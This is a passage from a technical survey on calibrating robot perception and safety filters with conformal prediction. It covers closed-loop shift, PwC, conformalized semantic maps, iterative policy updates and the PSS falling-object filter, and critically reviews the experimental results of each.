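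Missing candidates are a bigger problem for a filter than for a planner. If KnowNo's list lacks the correct action, the robot can offer "an option not listed here" and the person can supply it. But if the camera software never detects the telephone, no threshold can add it to the answer, and the filter has no region to enforce. When this happens in more than a fraction δ of episodes, calibration alone cannot reach the target.

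KnowNo's argument about staying on the calibrated path also fails for a filter. In KnowNo, the robot takes the same action whether the set contains only the correct option or three others too, because the person picks the correct one. A filter, however, enforces every constraint in the answer, including false ones. Suppose the calibration episodes come from a robot whose filter enforced only the true constraints. In use, a false constraint around a fruit bowl may send the arm along a longer path, from which the camera sees the laptop edge-on. The extractor has not missed anything yet, but its next image already differs from those in the calibration episodes. The engineer must then calibrate again or limit how far the filter can change the path.

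This shift does not occur if the software makes all its queries from images taken before the arm moves, because the filter cannot affect those images. But the robot would then have no information about a laptop that someone puts down after the arm starts moving.

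## Navigation in unseen rooms: errors that depend on where the robot goes

Suppose a robot has to cross a room full of chairs. A detector draws a box around each chair, and a planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. An engineer records the robot in many rooms and finds that, along its usual route through the middle, enlarging every box by 5 centimetres contains the chairs in 90% of rooms. But the larger boxes close a gap between two chairs, so the planner now sends the robot along the wall. From there the camera sees the chairs from behind, and the detector's boxes are 40 centimetres too short, so the 5-centimetre margin measured on the usual route is too small.

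This closed-loop shift can occur even if the new room is exchangeable with the calibration rooms, because the robot's own change of route causes it. Recalibrating along the wall may not help, because a margin of 40 centimetres could close that route too and send the robot along a third one, where the errors are different again. An engineer can avoid this cycle by calibrating for every route at once, or by changing the controller in steps small enough to bound their effect on the data.

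### One score per room

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrate for every route at once. Their method, PwC, uses a pretrained detector that returns three-dimensional boxes. In each calibration room, they run the detector from every position on a fixed list and compute a single nonconformity score for the room:

U = the smallest q such that A ⊆ B_s + q for every position s.

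Here A is the space inside the true boxes, B_s is the space inside the boxes predicted from position s, and "+ q" moves every face of every predicted box outwards by q. If the required margin is 10 centimetres from one position, 60 from another and 20 from a third, the room's score is the largest, 60 centimetres.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold on these scores, and the worst-score argument for episodes applies to rooms too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the enlarged boxes contain all the furniture in a new room from every position on the list. The planner cannot change this probability, because the score does not depend on which positions the robot visits.

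Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms with δ = 15%, and chose the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets. The resulting margin was 75 centimetres on every side of every box.

Nobody can compute a score that covers every possible position, so the researchers listed 2,000 positions in a room of 8 by 8 metres, about one for each 18-centimetre square. They had the planner build its routes from the same positions. The robot may still take pictures between them, so the guarantee also relies on the detector not doing much worse there.

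The score counts only the furniture visible from each position, so the planner must avoid hidden objects by staying out of space the camera has not yet seen. Dixit and colleagues treat sensor errors as part of the room, so each position has one fixed error. This allows errors at neighbouring positions to be strongly correlated. An error that changes during the run, such as one caused by a moving reflection, would require adding a time to each entry in the list of positions.

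### From correct boxes to collision-free motion

Boxes with an extra 75 centimetres on every side would fill much of a small room. PwC reduces the space they take up by combining views. After each picture, the software marks a point as occupied only if it was inside an enlarged box in every picture so far. For example, one view may give a box that extends 85 centimetres past the chair on the left and 65 on the right, and another view may give one that extends 60 on the left and 90 on the right. The map keeps only their overlap, which extends 60 centimetres on the left and 65 on the right and still contains the chair if both boxes do.

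This rule needs simultaneous coverage, because if the box from a single picture cuts off a chair leg, the leg disappears from the map for the rest of the run, however good the other pictures are. By contrast, a kitchen filter that keeps every constraint it receives needs only one correct answer to protect the laptop. PwC can discard false obstacles quickly because its calibration covers all views together.

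If every enlarged box contains the furniture it should, no part of that furniture is ever in the map's free space. The planner moves the robot only through free space and rejects any command that would make a later collision unavoidable, so the robot doesn't hit anything. The boxes fail this condition in at most a fraction δ of rooms, so collisions can happen in at most a fraction δ of rooms. This bound holds for any planner with these two properties, provided that the furniture stays still and the robot knows its own position and speed.

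### Tests with simulated and real chairs

Using PwC, the robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs each. It reached its goal slightly less often than when it used the detector's original boxes.

For comparison, Dixit and colleagues calibrated the detector on its miss rate averaged over rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 5 centimetres. With this margin, the share of runs in which the map marked part of a chair as free space exceeded the target at every level they tested. They also changed the planner to give ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The table shows the results for a target of 15%.

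| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a missed obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position (PwC) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position (PwC) | 10 | 2% | 0% |

Closed-loop shift, which the researchers blame for the averaging method's failure, is only part of the explanation. Even without any shift, a margin calibrated for single views would lead to a miss in many more than 15% of runs. The planner's effect is clearer in the collision rate, which fell from 14% with the first planner to 2% with the second, although the detector and margin were the same and misses became no rarer. Testing only the second planner would not have revealed the first one's higher collision rate.

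PwC's rates of 0% and 2% are far below the permitted 15%. The score accounts for the worst of 2,000 positions, but the robot visits only some of them. In most rooms with a bad position, that position causes no trouble on the robot's route.

Fine-tuning the detector on some of the rooms before calibration can reduce the margin. The usual training objective rewards overlap between the predicted and true boxes, regardless of which is larger. Dixit and colleagues changed it to penalise mainly the parts of an object outside the predicted box. With 200 rooms for training and 200 for calibration, the margin was 64 centimetres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 93 centimetres and the success rate fell to 76%, because the correction for a small calibration set outweighed the benefit of training.

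The next experiment used a four-legged robot in a real room with 30 different arrangements of four to eight chairs. With PwC's 73-centimetre margin from the simulation, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With the averaging method, the map missed an obstacle in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. Some passages were about 1.8 metres wide, and PwC's margin left the robot a strip of about 40 centimetres in them.

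Getting 27 safe trials out of 30 is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, but also with any true rate from about 73% to 98%. The guarantee did not strictly apply, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had at most five chairs, while most of the real rooms may have had more. The comparison between the two margins is stronger evidence than the match with the 85% target.

The method works for any detector output, not only boxes, that an engineer can enlarge by adjusting a single number, such as a confidence cut-off. In the kitchen, the engineer could photograph each calibration counter from a grid of camera positions and score it by the lowest confidence that the detector assigns to any true constraint from any position. A false constraint around a fruit bowl could then send the arm along a new path without invalidating the calibration, as long as the camera stayed within the grid.

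### Maps with a label for every cell

PwC treats all obstacles alike, but a robot may need to keep further from a person than from a tree. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate a map that also records what each object is. In their simulation, a wheeled robot must reach a goal while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees.

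The map divides the ground into cells 1 metre wide. Existing mapping software combines depth readings and segmented camera images, and assigns each cell a probability for every label, including "free". These probabilities change as the robot moves and takes more pictures. The researchers give each calibration environment one score:

s = the largest value of 1 − p_t(true label of cell j) over all cells j seen so far, all times t and all paths.

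Here p_t is the map's probability at time t. An environment gets a high score if even one cell has a low probability for its true label at one moment on one path. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a threshold ŝ, and in a new environment the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − ŝ.

The planner then assumes the most cautious label in each set. Suppose ŝ = 0.85, and a cell has a probability of 0.70 for "tree", 0.20 for "person" and 0.10 for "free". The set contains "tree" and "person", so the robot must keep 4 metres away instead of 0.5. It adds another metre, the width of a cell, because the map gives only the centre of the cell. If the set contains the true label, the distance for the most cautious label is at least the distance the robot needs.

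If these distances leave no route to the goal, the robot explores to reduce the uncertainty. The mission guarantee assumes that exploration eventually succeeds and that the planner finds a route whenever one exists. It also assumes that the sensor covers all directions and that its range is at least as long as the largest safety distance. The sensor must return a measurement for every object within that range, because a person it never registers has no cell in the map.

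When exploration takes too long, Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest lowering the target to the highest level at which a route exists. But the engineer would then choose the level after seeing how uncertain the map is, and standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for a level fixed in advance.

### Why missions succeed more often than maps

The researchers calibrated on 50 simulated outdoor environments and tested on 61 others. Each environment contained a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The person was often near the trees and partly hidden by them. In the table, a map is correct if every set contains the true label at every step. The first comparison planner treats the map's probabilities as accurate and adds labels to each cell's set until their total probability reaches the target. The second uses only the most likely label.

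| Planner | Target | Correct maps | Successful missions | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Map's own probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Most failures of the comparison planners involved people behind trees. The map labelled the cell "tree", and the robot was already too close by the time it recognised the person. Part of the gap in the fourth row arises because its 90% target applies to each cell separately, while the conformal planner's target applies to the whole map over the whole run.

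At the 90% target, six maps had an error but only two missions failed. A wrong set does no harm if the cell is far from the robot's route, or if a neighbouring cell of the same object has the correct label and already keeps the robot away. Other errors only make the robot stay further away than necessary, as when the set for a tree contains only "person". The planner that used the most likely label had errors in about 90% of its maps but failed only about a third of its missions. The episode miss rate is therefore a valid but loose bound on mission failures here.

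The theorem assumes a sensor that sees in all directions, but the test robot's camera covered only 90 degrees. Sundarsingh and colleagues observed no mission failures caused by this limited view. They suggest that a robot with such a camera could turn on the spot or avoid moving into its blind spots.

### Ten paths instead of all paths

Nobody can compute the largest error over every possible path, so Sundarsingh and colleagues sampled 10 paths in each calibration environment, between random starting points and goals. Each score is therefore equal to or lower than it would be over all paths, and the resulting threshold may be too low for the original guarantee.

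Part of the proof still holds for a new path drawn by the same sampling procedure. Its error cannot exceed the worst error in a group of 10 paths that includes it, so the sets along that path are correct with probability at least 90%. But the robot's real path does not come from this procedure. The planner uses the conformal sets to choose it, keeping well away from doubtful trees and making detours to explore. Closed-loop shift can therefore still occur, although the score over all paths was meant to exclude it.

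Dixit and colleagues could avoid this problem by restricting the planner to the positions in the calibration. Restricting it to 10 paths would leave the robot almost no freedom. A list of positions is also not enough for a semantic map, because the probabilities in a cell depend on all earlier measurements and therefore on the whole path.

The experiments showed no sign that sampling did much harm. The share of correct maps was 90.3% with 1 sampled path per environment, 87.7% with 5, 90.2% with 10 and 90.0% with 20. More paths mostly made the robot more cautious, and the average route grew from 64 metres with 1 path to 77 metres with 20. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that the stable coverage may be specific to these environments. With 61 tests, differences of a few percentage points could also be due to chance.

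Even a score over all paths would not protect against a different kind of environment. When the researchers changed the number and positions of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn instead of midday, the share of correct maps fell to 80.3% and the share of successful missions to 93.4%. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light. Six more maps failed than before, which suggests a real loss of coverage but does not prove one. The guarantee no longer applied, and missions stayed above the 90% target only because most map errors were harmless. The researchers also drove a real robot among people, cars, motorcycles and trees using the calibration from simulation, but reported only path lengths for that test.

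Other methods address changes in the environment directly. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) calibrates a robot's motion model on data from places that look similar to the new one. Its guarantee covers only the next state, so extending it to a whole run would need a further step such as the union bound. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the threshold to cover a whole set of possible distributions. To use this method, the engineer must know how far the new environments can differ from the old ones.

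### Changing the controller in small steps

A list of positions works for furniture but not for people who react to the robot. If a car drives closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may step aside, which makes a forecast that they will walk straight less accurate. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) allow each new controller to change the data but limit how much.

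Their car keeps the required distance plus a radius r from the pedestrian's predicted path. In round j, it uses the radius r_j and the controller π_j that results from it. The researchers repeat the drive n times, record the largest forecast error in each drive and compute a conformal threshold q_j. This threshold is valid for π_j but not for the next controller, π_{j+1}. Suppose, however, that a change in the car's commands can move the pedestrian by at most β times the size of that change. The forecast error can then grow by no more than this amount, so the next radius is large enough if

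r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖.

The double bars denote the largest difference between the two controllers' commands at any step. The underlying method is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage even if an adversary alters the data by a bounded amount. Here the alteration comes from the change of controller.

The inequality is circular, because π_{j+1} depends on r_{j+1}. The engineer can try different radii, compute the controller for each and keep the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A faster way is to assume that the controller changes by at most L for each unit of change in the radius. With κ = βL, it is enough that

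r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

For κ < 1, the smallest solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j, and
r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j.

Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the recorded drives give a threshold of 1.4 metres, and κ = 0.3. The next radius is (1.4 + 0.6)/1.3, or about 1.54 metres. The 14 centimetres above the threshold cover any change in the pedestrian's behaviour due to the smaller radius. If the threshold had been 2.3 metres, the new radius would be about 2.43 metres. With that threshold and κ above 1, raising the radius would not help, because every added centimetre could increase the error by more than a centimetre.

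The guarantee is that each new controller violates the safety distance with probability at most δ, with confidence 1 − ε over the calibration data. To get this confidence, the researchers replace δ in the calibration by the smaller value

δ − √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)).

For δ = 10% and ε = 5%, this is positive only if n is at least 150, so every round needs at least 150 new drives. The exact Beta distribution, which Dixit and colleagues use, would require only 29. The confidence also applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds with ε = 5%, the union bound on the chance that at least one calibration is misleading reaches 100%.

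The theorem also assumes that the first radius is safe, that the planner finds a feasible route in each round, and that small changes in state or command have limited effects on the car and the pedestrian. In a simulation with 1,000 drives per round, the radius and the cost of the car's route settled after a few rounds. Both the forecast regions and the safety distance kept their target rates. But κ sometimes exceeded 1, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues estimated it from simulated drives and adjusted it to improve performance. The experiment is therefore more a demonstration that the update rule works in practice than a test of the theorem.

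### When a larger margin makes the robot less safe

The same idea applies to a barrier-based filter with a learned model of the robot's motion. Hsu and Tsukamoto's filter subtracts a conformal bound on the model error from the barrier condition, but the bound comes from trajectories collected with a different controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this mismatch makes every run unsafe.

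The robot moves along a line and must keep its position x at or above zero. The learned model predicts that a command u produces the velocity u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, which is in the opposite direction. The calibration controller always commands −0.3. The model predicts that this drives the robot towards the boundary, but the robot actually moves away from it, so every calibration run is safe. For two-second runs from starting points between 0 and 1, the model error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

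The engineer uses 1.34 as the filter's margin, with a barrier gain of γ = 0.5. The filter then requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push the robot to safety. But the model has its sign reversed, so the real robot moves the other way and crosses the boundary within 1.2 seconds from every starting point. The model error exceeds 1.34 from the start because the new commands are much larger than those used in calibration. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a more cautious filter is not necessarily safer.

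To prevent this, the method collects new trajectories under each filter and enlarges the next margin by the same rule as for the car. The score and the filter's condition are those of Hsu and Tsukamoto, with r_{j+1} as the bound on the model error in round j + 1. If r_{j+1} satisfies the key inequality, the robot stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, again with confidence 1 − ε. The proof compares the old and new filters from the same starting state and bounds the difference between their scores. The starting states must come from the same distribution in every round, and some command must satisfy the stricter condition wherever the robot may go. The true dynamics, the learned model and the filter's commands must also vary smoothly enough for β to be finite.

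The test used a simulated point robot in a maze of 17 circular obstacles, with model errors that were largest near the obstacles. The coverage target was 90%, and each of the 20 rounds used 200 calibration trajectories. A margin calibrated only once covered the model error in 66.8% of the new filter's runs. Recalibrating in every round without the extra allowance gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 99.8%. The full method's margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 and settled within about two rounds.

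The drop to 66.8% is direct evidence of closed-loop shift, since the robot, the maze and the distribution of starting points stayed the same. Yet all three methods kept the robot safe in every run. The barrier condition allows for an error that points straight at the nearest obstacle, but many real errors point elsewhere. In a second test, balancing a pendulum, the margin calibrated once covered 98% of runs, so a change of controller does not always shift the data much.

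The theory is hardest to apply over long runs, because the general formula for β grows exponentially with time. A small difference between two controllers changes the robot's position slightly, which changes its later commands and moves the two paths further apart. The maze runs lasted 12 seconds. With the maze's barrier gain of γ = 10, the filter's command near an obstacle can change by 5 metres per second or more for each metre the robot moves, so the exponential term is at least about e^60 over a run. The researchers set κ to 0.3, but the general formula gives a κ many orders of magnitude above the limits of 1 for the closed-form update and 1/3 for guaranteed convergence. They suggest estimating β from data instead, which adds another source of error to the confidence statement.

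### What each remedy costs

The main drawback of calibrating over all positions is that the robot must keep farther from obstacles. Dixit and colleagues needed 75 centimetres of clearance around every chair, compared with 5 for the averaging method, and the robot could no longer pass through some gaps. Calibration also required 800,000 views, from 2,000 positions in each of 400 rooms. This is feasible in a simulator, where one map of the furniture supplies the correct answer for every view. In real homes, an engineer would need detailed scans to generate the views. But after calibrating once, the engineer can change the planner, the goal or the speed without collecting new data.

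Updating the controller step by step needs a smaller allowance, because the allowance covers only the difference between two successive controllers. But the first controller must already be safe, and each update requires new runs. Collecting hundreds of runs per round is easy in simulation but not with real pedestrians. The guarantee also applies to only one controller in one kind of task, so a new goal may require starting again.

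For a constraint extractor, the bound β would have to limit how fast the model's confidence can change as the camera moves. A vision-language model may recognise an open laptop from one angle and mistake it for a tray from a slightly different one, so any valid β could be too large to use. Calibrating over a list of positions does not require such a bound at those positions, but it can miss a sudden error between them.

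The list can cover just part of the room, because the PwC argument works for any set of positions that the robot cannot leave. In the kitchen, an engineer could choose a region above the counter for the arm's camera, calibrate only over views from that region, and have the filter keep the camera inside it. A smaller region has fewer awkward views that could raise the margin. But the filter must then satisfy one more constraint, and it may find no command that keeps both the camera in the region and the cup away from the laptop.

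## Falling objects: a vision-language model joined to a barrier-based filter

A filter that reacts only to obstacles in the robot's way will let the robot walk under a ceiling lamp that hangs by one screw. If the lamp falls, it may be too late for the robot to stop. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) built a system called PSS for such dangers. A vision-language model predicts how objects will move, conformal prediction adds a margin for error, and a barrier-based filter keeps the robot able to stop outside the predicted danger area. They tested PSS in simulation on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1.

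### From a video clip to a disc on the floor

PSS queries the model twice for each forecast. In the first query, the model receives a short video and the object's measured motion, and interprets the physical interaction. In the second, it receives the same input plus its first answer, and produces a structured record of the object, its attachment, and how and when it will move. One recorded output lists the ceiling fixture as "loose", its motion as free fall, and its release time as between 0 and 8 seconds ahead.

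An ordinary program turns the record into paths. It samples up to 17 release times from the interval and, for each one, computes a path in which the fixture hangs still, falls, and comes to rest on the floor. Each path extends 8 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. For a collapsing stack or a row of dominoes, the model predicts the motion directly, as five positions half a second apart.

The filter works on a floor plan. For object j and future time τ, let p̂_j be the average of the sampled positions, and d_j the largest distance from this average to any of them. If three samples put a sliding block 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres along a corridor, p̂_j is at 1.2 metres and d_j is 0.2 metres. The filter treats as occupied a disc around p̂_j with radius

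r_j + d_j + ρ_j,

where r_j is a known bound on the object's size and ρ_j is the conformal margin.

These formulas do not include height. A fixture that drops straight down has the same position on the plan whenever it comes loose, so d_j is zero, the disc lies beneath the fixture throughout the forecast, and a wrong release time does no harm. But the calibration also measures errors only on the plan, where a fixture that falls straight down has the same position as one that stays up. If an engineer let the robot walk under fixtures that the model classified as secure, she would have to separately count each wrong "secure" classification as a miss.

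Such mistakes are likely enough to matter. *PhysVista* (2026), a benchmark of real and AI-generated videos, found that vision-language models recognise what is in a scene well, but their physical reasoning is still incomplete.

### One score for all objects and forecasts

PSS requests a new forecast every second, and each forecast covers many future times. Kim and colleagues calibrate them all together. If t_k is the time of the k-th observation, the nonconformity score of a calibration trajectory is

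R = max over all listed (j, k, τ) of ‖p_j(τ) − p̂_j(τ; t_k)‖ / σ_j(τ; t_k).

The numerator is the distance between the object's true position at time τ and the position forecast at t_k. The scale σ_j is the largest error at the corresponding prediction time in a separate training set. Dividing by σ_j keeps the forecasts furthest ahead from dominating the score, as the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues do. A missing or invalid forecast makes the score infinite.

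With 1,000 calibration trajectories and δ = 5%, the threshold q̂ is the 951st smallest score, and the margin is ρ_j = q̂σ_j. The proposition of simultaneous occupancy coverage then states that, on a new trajectory,

P(the disc contains object j at time τ, for every listed j, k and τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The rank argument for worst scores shows that all the true positions lie within ρ_j of their forecasts with this probability. Adding r_j to the radius then covers the whole object. The proof does not use the spread d_j, which only enlarges the disc.

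With twenty forecasts of 80 future times each, a union bound would require at least 31,999 calibration trajectories for a single object, compared with 19 for the joint score.

The joint score also lets the software reject a new forecast and keep an older one, depending on where the robot is. If every forecast in the episode is covered, the one the filter uses is covered too. But the 95% coverage is an average over all trajectories, and it may be lower among those in which the filter accepted a particular update.

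Kim and colleagues adopted this kind of calibration from *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024), which plans a robot's route past three pedestrians. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses a similar score. The planner of Stamouli and colleagues allows a future position if at least one forecast, old or new, marks it as safe. One is enough because all the forecasts are valid together with probability at least 1 − δ. New forecasts can therefore only add free space, so a plan that works at the start remains available until the end.

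With this coverage guarantee, the whole mission is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the planner finds a route at the start. The theorem assumes that the robot moves exactly as modelled and does not affect the pedestrians. In a test with a 90% target, the joint regions held on 973 of 1,000 simulated trajectories, compared with 984 for the union bound. With 610 calibration trajectories, the joint method should cover close to 90%, so 97.3% is surprisingly high. The test trajectories may have been easier than the calibration ones.

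### Keeping a way to stop

PSS plans no route to the end of the task. It relies on a backup barrier function, which Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain in a tutorial. The engineer chooses an emergency manoeuvre in advance, such as braking. The software simulates this manoeuvre from the current state x for T seconds and computes

h(x) = min{smallest clearance along the way, terminal margin at the end}.

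The terminal margin is nonnegative if the robot ends in a state where the manoeuvre can keep it safe from then on, such as standing still in a clear place. A state x is recoverable if h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot driving towards a wall, h = p − v²/(2u_max), which is the distance p to the wall minus the stopping distance from Kim's condition.

The emergency manoeuvre then gives the filter at least one acceptable command in every recoverable state. While the robot carries out the manoeuvre, the rest of the simulated path stays the same, so the clearances along it do not shrink. This addresses Kim's criticism that many papers assume such a command exists without checking. The engineer must still find a suitable manoeuvre and terminal set, which *Braking within Barriers* (2025) calls the primary challenge of the method.

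The method can also be too cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that it checks the emergency manoeuvre instead of the robot's actual plan. A robot might have time to cross in front of a rolling ball, but the filter intervenes if braking halfway would leave the robot in the ball's path. An alternative called gatekeeper looks for the longest time the robot can follow its plan before switching to the manoeuvre, so it can allow the crossing.

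In PSS, the manoeuvre is to brake at 2.5v, where v is the robot's velocity, up to a limit of 2.0 metres per second squared in each direction. A robot walking straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second stops after 0.8/2.5 = 0.32 metres. Suppose the fixture has a radius of 0.30 metres and a conformal margin of 0.10 metres. The robot has a radius of 0.403 metres and needs a clearance of 0.05 metres, so its centre must stay about 0.85 metres from the point under the fixture. To stop in time, it must start braking at least 1.17 metres from that point.

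One of the comparison filters in the experiment ignores an object until its lowest point is 55 centimetres above the floor. A lamp falling from 2.5 metres covers those last 55 centimetres in about 0.08 seconds. The robot moves 6 or 7 centimetres in that time, whether it brakes or not.

### The two families of constraints

For PSS, the software compares the simulated braking path with a disc that may move. Let ξ_j(τ) be the gap between the robot and disc j at time τ if the robot brakes from now on, and let η_j be the terminal margin. Every 0.02 seconds, the filter looks for the command u closest to the controller's command that satisfies

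A_j(τ) · (u − u_brake) ≥ −3ξ_j(τ) for every object j and future time τ, and

B_j · (u − u_brake) ≥ −3η_j for every object j.

Here A_j(τ) and B_j measure how strongly the current command affects each margin. The first family of constraints keeps the braking path clear, and the second keeps the end of that path safe. If the command is u_brake, the left sides are zero, so both families hold whenever the margins are nonnegative.

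Suppose the robot walks at v = 0.8 metres per second towards a stationary disc and has D metres left before it would violate the clearance. Braking would leave a gap of η = D − 0.4v. An acceleration u changes this gap at a rate of −v − 0.4u, which equals −0.4(u + 2.5v), so the terminal constraint becomes

u ≤ 7.5η − 2.5v.

At D = 1 metre, the limit is 3.1 metres per second squared, more than the controller ever requests. At 0.50 metres, the robot must decelerate at 0.65 metres per second squared or more, and at 0.32 metres it must brake at the full 2.0. The end of the path sets the limit for a stationary disc, but for a rolling ball or a falling block the tightest constraint may come from an earlier moment.

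Braking doesn't help if the robot is already under the fixture when the first forecast arrives, because the robot would stop there. Kim points out more generally that a moving obstacle can reduce the safety margin whatever the robot does, so standing still may not be safe.

PSS takes its filter design from *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), which deals with pedestrians and vehicles hidden behind other objects. Its emergency manoeuvre moves the robot away from nearby hidden areas. The method assumes a maximum speed for hidden obstacles and allows for every place they could reach, so it needs no probabilities. *OcclusionCBF* proves that the robot avoids these obstacles however they move within that speed limit, provided its state is recoverable at the start and after every update. But in simulations with 50 moving obstacles and a robot that controls its acceleration, only 70 of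 100 trials succeeded. The others ended in a collision or with no acceptable command, so the theorem's conditions cannot always have held.

### From covered discs to a safe episode

By the composition inequality, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most 5% plus the chance that the robot collides even though every disc is correct. The second term is zero only if all the later steps in this table also hold.

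| Step | Status | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The discs contain all listed objects at all listed times with probability at least 95% | Proved for exchangeable trajectories and correct size bounds | The robot works in a different kind of building |
| The list includes every dangerous object, with a correct bound on its size | Assumed | A lamp is not on the list, or it shatters |
| The objects move independently of the robot | Assumed | The robot bumps into a stack |
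| The robot is also safe between the listed times | Only tested | A block crosses the path between two times |
| The robot can still brake safely when a new forecast takes effect | Checked at each update, but not guaranteed | The robot is already under the fixture |
| Some command satisfies all the constraints | Proved for the forecast constraints in recoverable states; checked at updates for fixed obstacles | Avoiding a wall conflicts with avoiding a disc |
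| The robot's body follows the planned motion | Only tested | A foot slips while the robot brakes |

Closed-loop shift can occur even when the objects move independently of the robot, because a robot that brakes early sees the fixture from different places than one that keeps walking. The proposition therefore requires the observations to be exchangeable too. When the robot affects the objects, the engineer needs forecasts that depend on the robot's actions, or a bound on its influence like the one Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use for pedestrians.

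The proposition covers only times on the calibration list, and the gaps between them can be large. The model predicts positions in a collapsing stack only every half second. The filter adds times in between so that its constraints are at most 0.15 seconds apart, but these are covered only if they were also on the list. A robot walking at 0.8 metres per second moves 12 centimetres in 0.15 seconds, more than twice the required clearance. An engineer who knows how fast the robot and the objects can move could enlarge the discs to cover movement between listed times.

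Updates are a weak point because a forecast can expire before the software accepts another. Before accepting a new forecast, the software checks that the robot is in a recoverable state under it and that the whole filter has a solution. If either check fails, the software keeps using the old forecast until it expires. A stack forecast lasts 2.5 seconds, so after two rejections in a row, it expires half a second before the next scheduled request. The robot then carries out an emergency response, which has no guarantee outside the recoverable states.

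Tracking matters because the filter treats the robot as a point whose acceleration it can set, while a separate controller moves the legs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this model does not certify the motion of the whole body, and they plan to add bounds on the tracking error. An engineer could calibrate such a bound on whole episodes, as Hsu and Tsukamoto do for model errors. The engineer would then enlarge the robot's radius by the bound and add the bound's failure probability to the 5%.

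### What the experiment tested

The benchmark has 30 physical cases, ten each with a ceiling fixture, a ball rolling into a stack, and falling dominoes. Some are controls in which nothing dangerous happens. Each method ran every case from five starting positions and headings, for 150 episodes per method. An episode counts as safe if the robot hits neither a moving hazard nor a fixed obstacle.

| Method | Safe episodes | Rate |
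|---|---|---|
| PSS | 149 | 99.3% |
| PSS without the conformal margin | 148 | 98.7% |
| Backup filter using current geometry | 65 | 43.3% |
| OmniVLA | 56 | 37.3% |
| Plain barrier filter using current geometry | 30 | 20.0% |

OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model for navigation by Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025), ran without a safety filter. Its commands came from a different controller with a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second, so its result provides little evidence about the filters. The two filters that used current geometry had exact measurements from the simulator, but only for objects within 55 centimetres of the floor.

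The backup filter used the same braking manoeuvre as PSS, so the difference of 56 percentage points comes mostly from the forecasts. This is strong evidence that a robot in these scenes needs to anticipate what will fall, but weaker evidence that it needs a vision-language model to do so, because the comparison did not include a simple rule such as never walking under hanging objects.

The conformal margin accounts for a difference of one episode. If the margin had no effect on safety, and chance changed the outcome in just one of the 150 starting configurations, that change would favour the full method half the time. The result therefore shows neither that the margin helps nor that it is useless. The margin is meant to protect against rare large errors, and 150 episodes based on 30 physical cases contain few of them.

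The high rate without the margin also shows that safety in this test depended little on coverage. With ρ_j = 0, the conformal position region shrinks to a single point, so almost every forecast would miss the object's true position at least slightly. Yet 148 episodes were safe, because the object's size bound, the spread over release times and the 5-centimetre clearance left room for error, and many errors do not affect the robot's path. The margin may also have been small. One published image of the fixture trial is labelled "q = 0.20". If this is the conformal threshold, the margin was only a fifth of the largest training error.

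A rate of 99.3% therefore doesn't confirm the 95% coverage. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two. To test coverage, they would have to count the episodes in which every disc contained its object at every listed time.

Stopping without a collision also counts as safe, even if the robot never reaches its goal. When a required forecast is invalid, PSS treats the whole floor as occupied, and if no valid forecast remains, the robot performs an emergency response. A model that never produced a valid forecast could therefore score well on safety, as long as nothing hit the robot where it stopped.

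Two trials outside the benchmark show that a robot using PSS can continue after it stops. In one, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose, waited, and then walked around the debris. In the other, it stopped as a stack began to fall and later reached its goal. But two selected trials cannot show how often this happens. The harmless controls would be the best test, because the robot has no reason to stop in them, but the benchmark's safe-episode rate counts a stop there as a success.

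## Testing whole episodes, and how low a failure rate can be certified

An engineer can also skip the analysis of individual queries, run the finished robot many times and count the unsafe episodes. PSS, for example, had one unsafe episode in 150. This count gives a bound on the robot's failure rate without labelled queries or a theory of the filter, but showing that the rate is very low takes a very large number of episodes.

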